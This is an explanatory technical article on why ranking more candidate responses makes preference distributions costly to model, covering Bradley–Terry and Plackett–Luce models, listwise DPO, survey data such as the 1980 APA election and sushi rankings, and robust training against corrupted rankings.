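# Why Ranking More Candidate Responses Makes Preference Distributions Costly to Model

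## Rankings, preference distributions and factorial growth

A preference distribution gives a probability to every possible ranking of the same set of items. In language model training, the items are candidate responses to one prompt, and the probabilities describe how often a judge, or a crowd of judges, would put the responses in each order. There are n! possible rankings of n responses (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), which is 24 for four responses and more than three million for ten. Meilă (2025) observes in *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* that n! is too large for most data sets to support a separate estimate for each ranking. This difficulty is older than language models, and Meilă's examples of things people rank are products in a store, candidates in an election and statements in a survey.

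### How ranked responses train a language model

To train a language model to follow people's preferences, developers first need a record of those preferences. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model already trained on text, draw prompts from a collection, and have existing models generate several responses to each prompt. A labeller then ranks all the responses to each prompt from best to worst. Papers on language models often write K for the number of responses, while statisticians tend to write n.

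OpenAI followed this procedure for InstructGPT, the instruction-following models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine responses at a time, and collected rankings for 33,000 training prompts. Ranking several responses at once saves labour. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that the labeller reads the prompt once and then judges the whole list, and that a model can sample a list of responses efficiently from a shared prompt.

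A model can judge responses in place of a person. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, had a second model of 11 billion parameters compare every pair, and labeled each response with its average win probability. The three training methods they plotted against list length all did better with lists than with pairs alone, and their own method kept improving as the lists grew. This gave developers a reason to want a larger n. However, *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that most preference data sets still hold one preferred and one rejected response per prompt.

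Judges also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. If the first figure refers to pairs, every pair is equally hard to judge and the labellers judge independently, then about 84% of them favour one response in each pair and 16% favour the other. No single ranking describes a group like that, so we model its preferences as a distribution over rankings.

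### Scores, weights and the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one real number, the score r. OpenAI built its reward model by removing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and training the rest to output a number instead of text.

Scores need a rule that connects them to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each response gets a weight w, the exponential of its score, and the probability that response A beats response B is A's share of the two weights:

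P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by w(A) turns this into 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), the logistic function of the score difference, which papers write as σ(r(A) − r(B)). If A has three times the weight of B, its score is about 1.1 higher and it wins 75% of the time.

Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, because only the differences between scores matter. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores until the labellers' own written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also cannot represent the preferences of some populations. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that if A beats B with probability above one half, A must have the higher score. But if three judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores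 can reproduce those majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Developers train the reward model to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they compute the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and they adjust the network to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.29 when the model gives the preferred response a 75% chance of being chosen, and 1.39 when it gives a 25% chance. Developers usually split a ranking of more than two responses into its pairs and apply this loss to each, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model (the "policy") to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the reference model it started from. The whole process is called reinforcement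 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls the DPO loss the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

The derivation starts from the reinforcement-learning problem just described. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. For any given scores, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

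p(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add to 1. It runs over every text the model could produce, so computing it is expensive. (It is a sum over responses. It has nothing to do with rankings or with n!.) Solving the equation for the score gives:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so Z cancels. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, so Rafailov and colleagues could substitute it directly into the loss above and train the policy by minimising that loss.

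The policy therefore implies a score for each response, equal to β log(p(y)/q(y)) up to an added constant. The response's weight is the probability ratio p(y)/q(y) raised to the power β. With β at 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues chose, A's ratio must be 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) times B's for the model to give A a 75% chance of beating B. In a long response, small changes to the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce a difference this large, because the response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

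Rafailov and colleagues use the phrase "human preference distribution" for the probability that one response beats another. With two responses, there are only two possible rankings, so this one number determines the probability of both. With three or more, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each pairwise preference but doesn't determine the probability of each complete ranking. The usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model, which draws the top response with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and repeats with the rest.

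### Counting rankings

There are n! ways to rank n responses, because there are n choices for first place, n − 1 for second and so on down to 1 for last. Three responses A, B and C have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Adding a tenth response to a set of nine multiplies the number of rankings by ten, because the new response can go in any of ten places in each existing ranking.

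| Responses n | Rankings n! | Pairs n(n−1)/2 | log2(n!), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 21 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 36 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | 190 | 61.1 |

The last column gives the information in one ranking when all rankings are equally likely. For nine responses it is 18.5 bits, so a procedure that asks a judge about one pair at a time needs at least 19 questions to guarantee a complete ranking. The ranking determines the order of all 36 pairs, but many of these can be inferred without asking, because a judge who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

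For larger n, Stirling's approximation is handy:

n! ≈ √(2πn) · (n/e)^n

Eberl (2026) proves the formula in *Stirling's formula*. At n = 10 it yields about 3,598,700, which is 0.8% too low. PrimePages' *Stirling's formula* bounds the error with a correction factor between 1 and e^(1/(12n)), by which the approximation must be multiplied to give the true value. The dominant term, (n/e)^n, grows faster than exponentially because its base increases along with its exponent, whereas in exponential growth each additional response would multiply the count by the same number. The number of bits grows only about as fast as n log n, more slowly than the number of pairs.

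A judge may also give a partial ranking, such as a top-k ranking, which lists the k best responses in order and leaves the others unordered below them. There are n!/(n − k)! possible top-k rankings of n responses. For the top three of ten responses that is 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, and for the top three of twenty it is 6,840. The number grows quickly with k, and the top ten of twenty allow about 670 billion lists. At k = n − 1 there are as many lists as full rankings, because the one remaining response must come last.

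Allowing ties increases the count. Three responses have 13 possible results if a judge can declare some of them equal: the six rankings without ties, six in which exactly two responses tie (three possible pairs, each either above or below the third response), and one in which all three tie. The *Fubini numbers* entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives 3, 13, 75 and 541 for n = 2 to 5. For ten responses the count is 102,247,563, about 28 times 10!. Liu and colleagues point out that ties are common in ranking data and that most training methods force an order on tied responses, so the strict count n! is already a simplification.

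### How many numbers a model has to fix

A distribution with its own probability for each ranking has n! − 1 free parameters, because the n! probabilities must add to 1. Recording only pair probabilities (the probability that one given response ranks above another) takes n(n − 1)/2 numbers, since the chance that B is above A is one minus the chance that A is above B. A scoring model has n − 1 free parameters, because adding the same constant to all n scores leaves the distribution unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma, showing that under the Plackett–Luce model, and so under Bradley–Terry, two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt give the same preference distribution.

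For nine responses the three counts are 362,879, 36 and 8.

These counts apply to one prompt and one set of responses. OpenAI's reward model had six billion parameters, but for any particular nine responses its output provides only eight numbers that affect the probabilities. All prompts share the six billion parameters, which is a large part of the appeal of scores. A table of probabilities for the nine responses to one prompt contains no information about the responses to the next. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) describes the same arrangement for search engines, where every query has its own distribution over documents and all the distributions share one set of parameters.

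The smaller descriptions lose information about the distribution. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A, while everyone in a second population ranks them at random. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. A scoring model fitted to these pair probabilities gives all three responses the same score. Under the Plackett–Luce model, B then comes first a third of the time, but nobody in the divided population puts B first. The full distribution, which has five free parameters for three responses, distinguishes the two populations.

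### Where the factorial enters a computation

A preference distribution has n! entries, but not every use of it takes n! steps. The factorial comes up in four tasks, and in some of them only for certain models.

*Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions* puts the practical limit for estimating a probability for every ranking at around ten items. At eight bytes per probability, the table for ten responses takes 29 megabytes of memory, and the table for twenty takes about 19 exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Data becomes too sparse with far fewer responses. If OpenAI had collected 33,000 rankings of one set of nine responses, instead of rankings for 33,000 different prompts, it would have had one observation for every eleven possible rankings. Huang and Guestrin (2010), in *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings*, call representing such distributions daunting for this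 reason. They also warn that the usual remedy in statistics, assuming that parts of the data are independent of each other, suits rankings badly in its full form because it forces too many rankings to have probability zero.

*Computing a normalising constant.* Some models give each ranking an unnormalised value, then divide it by the sum of the values over all n! rankings so that the probabilities add to 1. One example is the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability falls exponentially with its distance from a central ranking. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) writes the model's normalising constant as a sum over every permutation. This sum can still be quick to compute. When the distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, Meilă gives the sum as a product of n short factors.

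Marginalising over an incomplete observation means adding up the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with what a judge reported. If the judge names only the best of ten responses, 9! = 362,880 rankings agree with the report. If the judge compares one pair out of the ten, half of all the rankings agree, or about 1.8 million. If the judge splits the ten into five good and five bad responses without ordering either group, the number is 5! × 5! = 14,400. The same sum arises in *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023), whose model orders items by score and then cuts the order into groups. A group of m items has m! internal orders, all of which lead to the same grouping, and the paper concludes that the exact probability of a grouping is in general intractable. Some models avoid the sum for some observations. In the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that a response comes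 first is its share of the total weight, so it can be calculated without adding up the probabilities of the 362,880 rankings.

*Averaging or searching over all rankings.* An average over a preference distribution, such as the expected value of some measure of ranking quality, is a sum with n! terms when written out directly. So is the cross-entropy between two distributions, a standard measure of how well one of them predicts data from the other. Meilă found a recursion that computes it in polynomial time for a generalised form of the Mallows model, but the recursion relies on the structure of that family. Finding the single best ranking requires a search over the same n! rankings instead of a sum. According to *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, finding the central ranking of a Mallows model by going through all the candidates is infeasible for large n. *Learning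 Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* (2025), which trains transformers (the network type behind current language models) to represent distributions over permutations, likewise reports that when a task requires search, computing time often limits the method before memory does.

A scoring model such as Plackett–Luce can give the probability of one observed ranking without enumerating the others. Liu and colleagues write that probability as a product of fractions, one for each position. The first fraction is the top response's weight divided by the sum of all n weights. The second is the runner-up's weight divided by the sum of the remaining n − 1 weights, and so on down to the last fraction, which is 1. For nine responses, a computer can build all the denominators with eight additions by keeping a running total from the bottom of the list up. The calculation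 never uses the other 362,879 rankings, but the probabilities of all the rankings still add to 1, because at each step the remaining responses' probabilities of being chosen next add to 1.

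## Two surveys: estimating a probability for every ranking

A scoring model generates all n! probabilities from n scores, so it doesn't have to estimate each one separately. The more direct method is to ask many people to rank the same items and use the share who give each ranking as its probability. This method assumes nothing about what people's preferences look like, but it needs a lot of people. An election with five candidates had enough voters, but a survey about ten kinds of sushi had far too few respondents.

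### Observations per ranking

In 1980 the American Psychological Association (APA) held an election in which members could rank five candidates for president. Diaconis analysed the votes of the 5,738 people who ranked all five in *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (1989). Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so the average ranking received about 48 votes.

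*Markov Bases for Noncommutative Fourier Analysis of Ranked Data* (Diaconis and Eriksson, 2004) lists the vote count for every ranking. The rarest received 11 votes, and the most common (Kiesler, Bevan, Iscoe, Wright, Siegle) received 186. Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, which is 7 votes for an average ranking and 14 for the most common one. The differences between rankings are much larger, so the observed shares are reasonable estimates of the probabilities. But they describe only people who voted. Diaconis and Eriksson warn that those who chose to vote probably differed from most of the APA's 100,000 or so members, and more ballots would not correct for that.

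Toshihiro Kamishima published the sushi survey in 2003. The data set's reference page, *sushi_rankings*, lists complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 5,000 people. PrefLib's *Sushi Data*, an entry in a public library of preference data, describes them as strict orders, meaning nobody could declare a tie.

Ten kinds of sushi have 3,628,800 possible rankings, or about 726 for each of the 5,000 people surveyed. Even if no two people agreed, the survey would cover only 0.14% of the rankings. All the others get an observed share of zero, even if the next person to answer would give one of them. The rankings that do appear get shares that are too high, since a ranking that only one person gave gets a probability of 1/5,000, which is 726 times the average. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a model built from these shares would also have infinite loss on new data as soon as someone gave a ranking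 to which it assigned zero.

Assuming that only a few rankings matter doesn't help because, as Huang and Guestrin argue, people are often indifferent among several items. A person indifferent among six kinds of sushi could put them in any of 720 orders. Huang and Guestrin also wrote in 2010 that the APA election was the only five-item data set they knew of in which every possible ranking appeared, and that no data set with more items had this property.

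### How many rankings are enough

We can measure an estimate's error by its total-variation distance from the true distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. This distance equals the largest error in the estimated probability of any event, so at a distance of 0.1, the estimated probability of any statement about the rankings ("Kiesler comes first", "Bevan beats Wright") is off by at most ten percentage points.

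*A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives the number of observations needed to learn a distribution to within a distance ε when we know nothing about its shape. For rankings of n responses, this number is of order n!/ε², plus a term of order log(1/δ)/ε² that keeps the chance of failure below δ.

The argument for the upper bound is short. Suppose m people each give a ranking. If a ranking has true probability p, its observed share typically misses p by at most √(p/m). The sum of these errors is largest when all n! rankings are equally likely, and half of that sum gives:

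average error ≤ ½ · √(n!/m)

One person's answer can change the total error by at most 1/m, so the error is rarely far above its average. Canonne concludes that n!/ε² observations are enough if this number also exceeds (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ). With ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), the second quantity is 738, so the factorial term sets the sample size.

For five candidates and ε = 0.1, n!/ε² is 12,000 rankings. For ten kinds of sushi it is 362,880,000, or about 72,600 surveys the size of Kamishima's. Halving ε would quadruple both numbers. The election needs fewer than 12,000 ballots to reach that error, since the formula above already puts the average error at no more than 0.072 with the 5,738 it had. For the sushi survey the formula gives a limit of 13.5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1.

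These are worst-case numbers. If nearly everyone gave the same ranking, a few dozen answers would reveal it. Valiant and Valiant show in *Instance Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions* that "de-noising" the observed shares can often give a much more accurate estimate without any prior assumption about the distribution. But a method without assumptions has to treat the 3.6 million rankings as unrelated labels. It can't use thousands of answers with fatty tuna near the top as evidence that another such ranking is more likely than one with fatty tuna at the bottom.

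Answering a single question chosen in advance takes much less data. 5,000 people are enough to estimate the share who put fatty tuna first with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, however many items there are. The sushi survey therefore has plenty of information about individual items and small groups of them, and a model can be built on that information instead of on whole rankings.

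### Position frequencies and Fourier summaries

The simplest summary counts how often each item takes each position. Huang and Guestrin give these counts for the election:

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Bevan | 1,053 | 1,519 | 1,313 | 1,002 | 851 |
| Ira Iscoe | 775 | 1,077 | 1,415 | 1,416 | 1,055 |
| Charles Kiesler | 1,609 | 960 | 793 | 1,050 | 1,326 |
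| Max Siegle | 1,172 | 972 | 1,089 | 1,164 | 1,341 |
| Logan Wright | 1,129 | 1,210 | 1,128 | 1,106 | 1,165 |

Kiesler has the most first places, but he also has more last places than anyone except Siegle. Diaconis called this a "hate vote". Bevan's average position is slightly better than Kiesler's (2.84 against 2.92), and Diaconis and Eriksson note that the winner depends on the voting method. Kiesler wins under plurality voting, and Bevan wins under the Borda count, which adds up positions.

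This is a first-order summary. A second-order summary counts how often each pair of items takes each pair of positions. For ten kinds of sushi, the first-order table has 100 entries with an average of 500 people in each. The second-order table has 8,100 entries with an average of 56 people, slightly more than the election's average number of voters per ranking. The third-order table, which covers triples, has 518,400 entries with an average of only seven people, so the survey has enough data to estimate the second-order table well but not the third-order one.

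Diaconis showed that these tables are the first terms of a Fourier analysis. In signal processing, a Fourier transform splits a sound into frequencies, and a few low frequencies often approximate it well. The version for rankings splits the 120 vote counts into an average and several parts that don't overlap, starting with what the position table adds to the average, then what pairs of candidates add to that. Because the parts are orthogonal, their squared sizes add up, and we can work out how much of the variation in the counts each one explains. The sizes that Diaconis and Eriksson report give these shares:

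| Part | Free numbers | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate in one position | 16 | 34% |
| Two candidates in two positions, in either order | 25 | 53% |
| Two candidates in two positions, with their order | 36 | 9% |
| Everything else | 42 | 4% |

The position table thus leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Adding unordered pairs raises the explained share to 87%, using 41 free numbers instead of 119. Diaconis and Eriksson tested whether the pair part could have arisen by chance. In 100 randomly generated sets of ballots with the same position table as the real election, the pair part averaged 16 on their scale, compared with 459 in the real data.

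The pair part has a political explanation. According to Diaconis and Eriksson, the APA was divided between academics and clinicians and almost split in two just after the election. Bevan and Kiesler were in one camp, and Siegle and Wright were in the other. By the printed counts, 1,233 voters put Bevan and Kiesler in the top two positions. The position table accounts for about 757 of them, and the other 476 come from voters treating the two as a pair. Siegle and Wright also share the top two positions more often than their individual popularity would predict.

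Someone who kept only the position table would lose all this. The approximation built from it gives the most common ranking about 90 votes instead of 186. If every voter gave the same ranking, the approximation would assign a negative number of votes to any ranking that moved all five candidates from their places in it. It also can't distinguish some very different populations. For example, three judges who rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B put each response in each position once, which gives the same position table as judges who rank at random.

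Huang, Guestrin and Leonidas Guibas later developed algorithms that update a distribution using only its low-frequency terms, without returning to the n! probabilities. These terms suit diffuse distributions such as the election's, but a summary of order s needs a number of terms that grows as n^(2s). *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* (2014) concludes that the low-frequency assumption fits rankings less well than other uses of permutations. It adds that a top-k observation is hard to handle in Fourier form unless k is very small.

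### Riffled independence

Huang and Guestrin's own solution is to divide the items into two groups and assume that people rank each group separately, then merge the two lists. They call it riffled independence, after the riffle shuffle, in which a dealer cuts a deck into two piles and interleaves them without changing the order within either pile. If the groups are A and B, then:

P(ranking) = P(interleaving) × P(order within A) × P(order within B)

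The interleaving records only which group occupies each position. For example, a voter might rank Kiesler above Bevan among the academics and Wright above Siegle among the clinicians. Merging these two lists in the pattern "academic, clinician, clinician, academic" gives Kiesler, Wright, Siegle, Bevan.

Dividing ten kinds of sushi into two groups of five gives 252 ways to interleave the groups and 120 orders within each group. This leaves 489 free parameters instead of 3,628,799. The 5,000 people provide an average of 20 observations per interleaving and 42 per order within a group, which is enough to estimate the probabilities by counting.

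Ordinary independence is much more restrictive, because it fixes which positions each group can occupy. When Huang and Guestrin fitted it to the election, the closest distribution always put Kiesler first, so the 96 rankings in which he isn't first had zero probability. They measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. Here it was infinite, because voters gave at least one ranking to which the model assigned zero probability.

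Riffled independence did far better. Separating Iscoe from the other four candidates gave a divergence of 0.0398, while separating Kiesler gave 0.0841, so the choice of groups matters. Giving all 120 rankings equal probability yields about 0.15 on the printed counts. Huang and Guestrin then split the remaining four candidates and found Bevan and Kiesler in one group and Siegle and Wright in the other. This agrees with Diaconis's conjecture that voters chose a camp first and then a candidate within it. The two-level model has only 11 free numbers and a divergence of 0.0676.

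With five candidates, a computer can try every possible division. For more items, Huang and Guestrin take every set of three and measure how well the position of one item predicts the order of the other two. If the first item belongs to a different group from the other two, its position should not predict their order, so the algorithm looks for the division that leaves the least dependence across groups. Its running time is polynomial in n, and it needs relatively little data. When they resampled the election ballots, about a quarter of samples with fewer than 100 ballots produced the same hierarchy as the full data, and almost all samples of 1,000 did. On the 5,000 sushi rankings, the method grouped the tuna sushi together.

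Updating the model with incomplete answers can also take little computation. A comparison between two items in the same group changes only the probabilities for that group's order, and *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* reports efficient updates from top-k observations for any k.

The two-level model ignores any connection between its three factors, but the election had one. By Diaconis and Eriksson's counts, about 28% of voters ranked both academics above both clinicians, and 65% of these voters preferred Kiesler to Bevan. Another 22% ranked both clinicians above both academics, and only 39% of them preferred Kiesler. The model has to give both groups the overall figure of 50%, so it cannot show that Kiesler was more popular than Bevan among voters who favoured the academics and less popular among those who favoured the clinicians.

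## DPO on full rankings: the Plackett–Luce model

Counting votes and splitting items into groups both require many rankings of the same items. Language model developers usually have one ranking of each set of responses and need probabilities for responses that nobody has ranked. The Plackett–Luce model computes these probabilities from the responses' scores. R. L. Plackett and R. Duncan Luce introduced it independently, according to *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025). In an appendix to their DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used it to extend DPO from pairs to rankings of any length.

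### A ranking as a series of choices

A judge in this model fills the places from the top down, choosing each response with a probability equal to its share of the weight still available. The last response takes the last place without any choice, so a ranking's probability is a product of n − 1 fractions. For three responses ranked A-B-C:

P(ABC) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

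Suppose A has weight 4, B has weight 2 and C has weight 1. The six rankings then have these probabilities:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability | Loss (−log probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.97 |
| ACB | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.190 | 1.66 |
| BAC | 2/7 | 4/5 | 0.229 | 1.48 |
| BCA | 2/7 | 1/5 | 0.057 | 2.86 |
| CAB | 1/7 | 4/6 | 0.095 | 2.35 |
| CBA | 1/7 | 2/6 | 0.048 | 3.04 |

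A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities add up to two thirds. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same answer, 4/(4 + 2), without using C. The same is true for any subset of the responses, so we can ignore the responses outside it. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls the model "context independent", and explains that we don't need to know whether a judge ranked only these responses or a longer list that somebody later cut down. A comparison of one pair out of ten therefore doesn't require a sum over the 1.8 million rankings that agree with it. Some other incomplete observations do require such a sum, including the sets with unordered members that *Mult-DPO* (2026) handles for recommender systems.

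Multiplying out the fractions gives a shorter formula. If we include the last response's fraction, which is 1, the numerators always multiply to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, whatever the order. Only the denominators depend on the ranking, and they are running totals of the weights from the bottom of the list up. For ABC, the totals are 1, 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7. Their product is 21, and 8/21 is 0.381. In logarithms:

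log P(ranking) = (sum of all scores) − (sum of the logs of the running totals)

The running totals take n − 1 additions and their logs take n more operations, so the time grows linearly with n. This hardly matters in practice, because getting the scores takes far more computation. In DPO, each score requires running a language model over an entire response.

### From scores to a training loss

In DPO, a response's score is β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z, where p and q are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Taking the exponential gives the weight:

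w(y) = Z^β · (p(y)/q(y))^β

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so all the responses in a ranking have the same factor Z^β. Write a, b and c for the remaining factors of A, B and C. The first choice in the ranking ABC then has the probability

Z^β·a / (Z^β·a + Z^β·b + Z^β·c) = a / (a + b + c)

The second choice has one term fewer in its denominator, but each remaining term still contains Z^β, so it cancels again. The same happens at every later choice. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the result into the Plackett–Luce formula and train the policy to minimise the negative log-probability of the observed ranking:

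L(y1, …, yn) = −Σ log [ v(yi) / (v(yi) + v(yi+1) + … + v(yn)) ], where v(y) = (p(y)/q(y))^β

The sum runs over the n − 1 choices. With two responses, there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) derives the same formula by treating each choice as a separate classification problem whose correct answer is the best-ranked response still available.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution doesn't restrict the model. As long as the reference model gives every response a positive probability, for any reward function there is a policy that reproduces its ranking probabilities.

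The loss changes each response's score by an amount that depends on its rank. Suppose the policy currently gives A, B and C the weights 4, 2 and 1, and the judge ranks them ABC. Choosing A first contributes 0.56 to the loss, and then choosing B over C contributes 0.41. A gradient step raises A's score by 0.43 and lowers C's by 0.48 (in units of the step size). It raises B's score by only 0.05, because the first choice lowers B's score and the second raises it by almost the same amount.

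Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, used this loss to train models that describe videos. They avoided the cost of human rankings by constructing the order themselves. They started with an accurate, detailed caption and had a language model insert errors one at a time, producing a chain of captions. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before it, so the number of errors determines its rank. They built 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections.

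A judge model scored the trained models' captions from 1 to 10. On one of the collections, a one-billion-parameter model trained on full rankings scored 7.67 for relevance and 7.72 for descriptiveness. The same model scored 7.57 and 7.59 when it was trained on the whole chain with only the best caption identified. The order of the other captions seems to have helped, though only by about a tenth of a point. Human evaluators on 100 videos preferred the captions from full-ranking training 53% of the time, but the sample is too small for a result that close to 50% to be conclusive.

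### Training against the worst ranking

Blume and colleagues knew the order of their captions because they had put the errors in. Most rankings are less reliable, because judges are inconsistent, two responses can be almost equally good, and reward models make mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss to allow for this unreliability.

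The ordinary loss treats the observed ranking as certain, which amounts to a distribution with all its probability on that one ranking. Wu and colleagues consider every distribution over the n! rankings within a total-variation distance ρ of this one, and they train the policy on whichever of them gives the highest expected loss. The distance from a distribution concentrated on one ranking is simply 1 minus the probability that the other distribution gives to that ranking. The observed ranking must therefore keep a probability of at least 1 − ρ, and the rest can go to any other rankings. The expected loss is highest when all of it goes to the single ranking with the largest loss:

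robust loss = (1 − ρ) · L(observed ranking) + ρ · max L(any ranking)

The maximum is over all n! rankings, but Wu and colleagues show that sorting the responses finds it. The worst ranking lists them from lowest to highest current score.

The sum of the scores is the same for every ranking, so the loss depends on the ranking only through the running totals, and it grows as they grow. Swapping two neighbouring responses when the higher-scoring one is on top changes only the total that includes the lower-placed response but not the one above it. After the swap, that total includes the higher-scoring response instead, so both the total and the loss grow. Repeating such swaps puts any ranking into ascending order of score and never lowers the loss, so no ranking has a larger loss than the ascending one.

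In the example, the running totals for the ranking ABC multiply to 21. Swapping A and B gives BAC, with a product of 35. Then swapping A and C gives BCA, with 140, and finally swapping B and C gives CBA, with 168. CBA is the ascending order and has the smallest probability in the table, 8/168. If the judge's ranking was ABC and ρ is 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 3.04 = 1.07.

Sorting takes O(n log n) time, and the two losses take O(n) each. For nine responses, this replaces 362,880 loss calculations with one sort and two loss calculations. The experiments used lists of at most four responses, which have at most 24 rankings, so checking every ranking would have been easy, but the shortcut becomes necessary for longer lists.

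The worst-case term depends on the policy's current scores, not on the judge's ranking. It is smallest when all the scores are equal, because every ranking then has probability 1/n!, while unequal scores give at least one ranking a lower probability. Minimizing it therefore moves the scores closer together and makes the policy's distribution over rankings more uniform. If ρ is 1, the loss doesn't depend on the judge's ranking at all, so the policy can't learn from it.

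Wu and colleagues also prove guarantees for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalising term. If the lists of responses are fixed in advance, the robust loss is convex, so gradient methods approach its global minimum. The number of training examples that guarantees an error below ε grows as 1/ε² and as the square of the list length. If the policy generates the responses during training, the loss is no longer convex. Training is then guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient nearly vanishes, and the number of examples that guarantees this grows roughly as the sixth power of the list length. These numbers are upper bounds, and a language model whose features change during training isn't log-linear, so they are a poor guide to how much data a real training run needs.

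### Results with corrupted rankings

The offline experiments used UltraFeedback, a public data set with four responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues corrupted some of the training rankings in one of two ways. "Near-tie" corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest original ratings. "Top-rank" corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place, which is a more serious error because the first choice is made from the whole list.

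They then compared each model's ranking of held-out responses with the uncorrupted ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.35 means about two thirds of the pairs agree. The table gives τ for two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss and the robust loss at ρ = 0.05.

| Training rankings | 0.6B, ordinary | 0.6B, robust | 8B, ordinary | 8B, robust |
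|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% corrupted | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, all corrupted | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% corrupted | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Top-rank, all corrupted | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss did better in all eight corrupted conditions and worse in both uncorrupted ones, but most of the differences are small. For the smaller model with uncorrupted rankings and ρ = 0.10, Wu and colleagues report a τ of 0.284 in their main comparison and 0.261 in a separate test of different values of ρ. If results for the same setting can vary by 0.023, only the gains in the last row (0.035 and 0.043) are clearly larger than that variation. In that row, every training ranking has the wrong response in first place, and even the robust models lost more than 40% of their τ.

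The results are also sensitive to ρ. At ρ = 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary loss in nine of the ten conditions. In the separate test on uncorrupted rankings, τ fell from 0.291 with no correction to 0.126 at ρ = 0.5 and −0.054 at ρ = 1. We would expect a τ near zero from a loss that ignores the judge's ranking.

In the online experiments, the policy generated its own responses during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. Without the correction, longer lists didn't help the 8B model. The reward model scored the trained model's responses above the starting model's on 67.2% of prompts after training with lists of two, and on 65.6% after training with lists of four. The correction, with ρ = 0.05, raised these figures to 69.5% and 71.9%. GPT-4, as an outside judge, compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the data set. Without the correction,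 it chose the trained model's response on 25.0% of prompts for lists of two and 23.8% for lists of four. With the correction, these figures were 27.7% and 28.9%.

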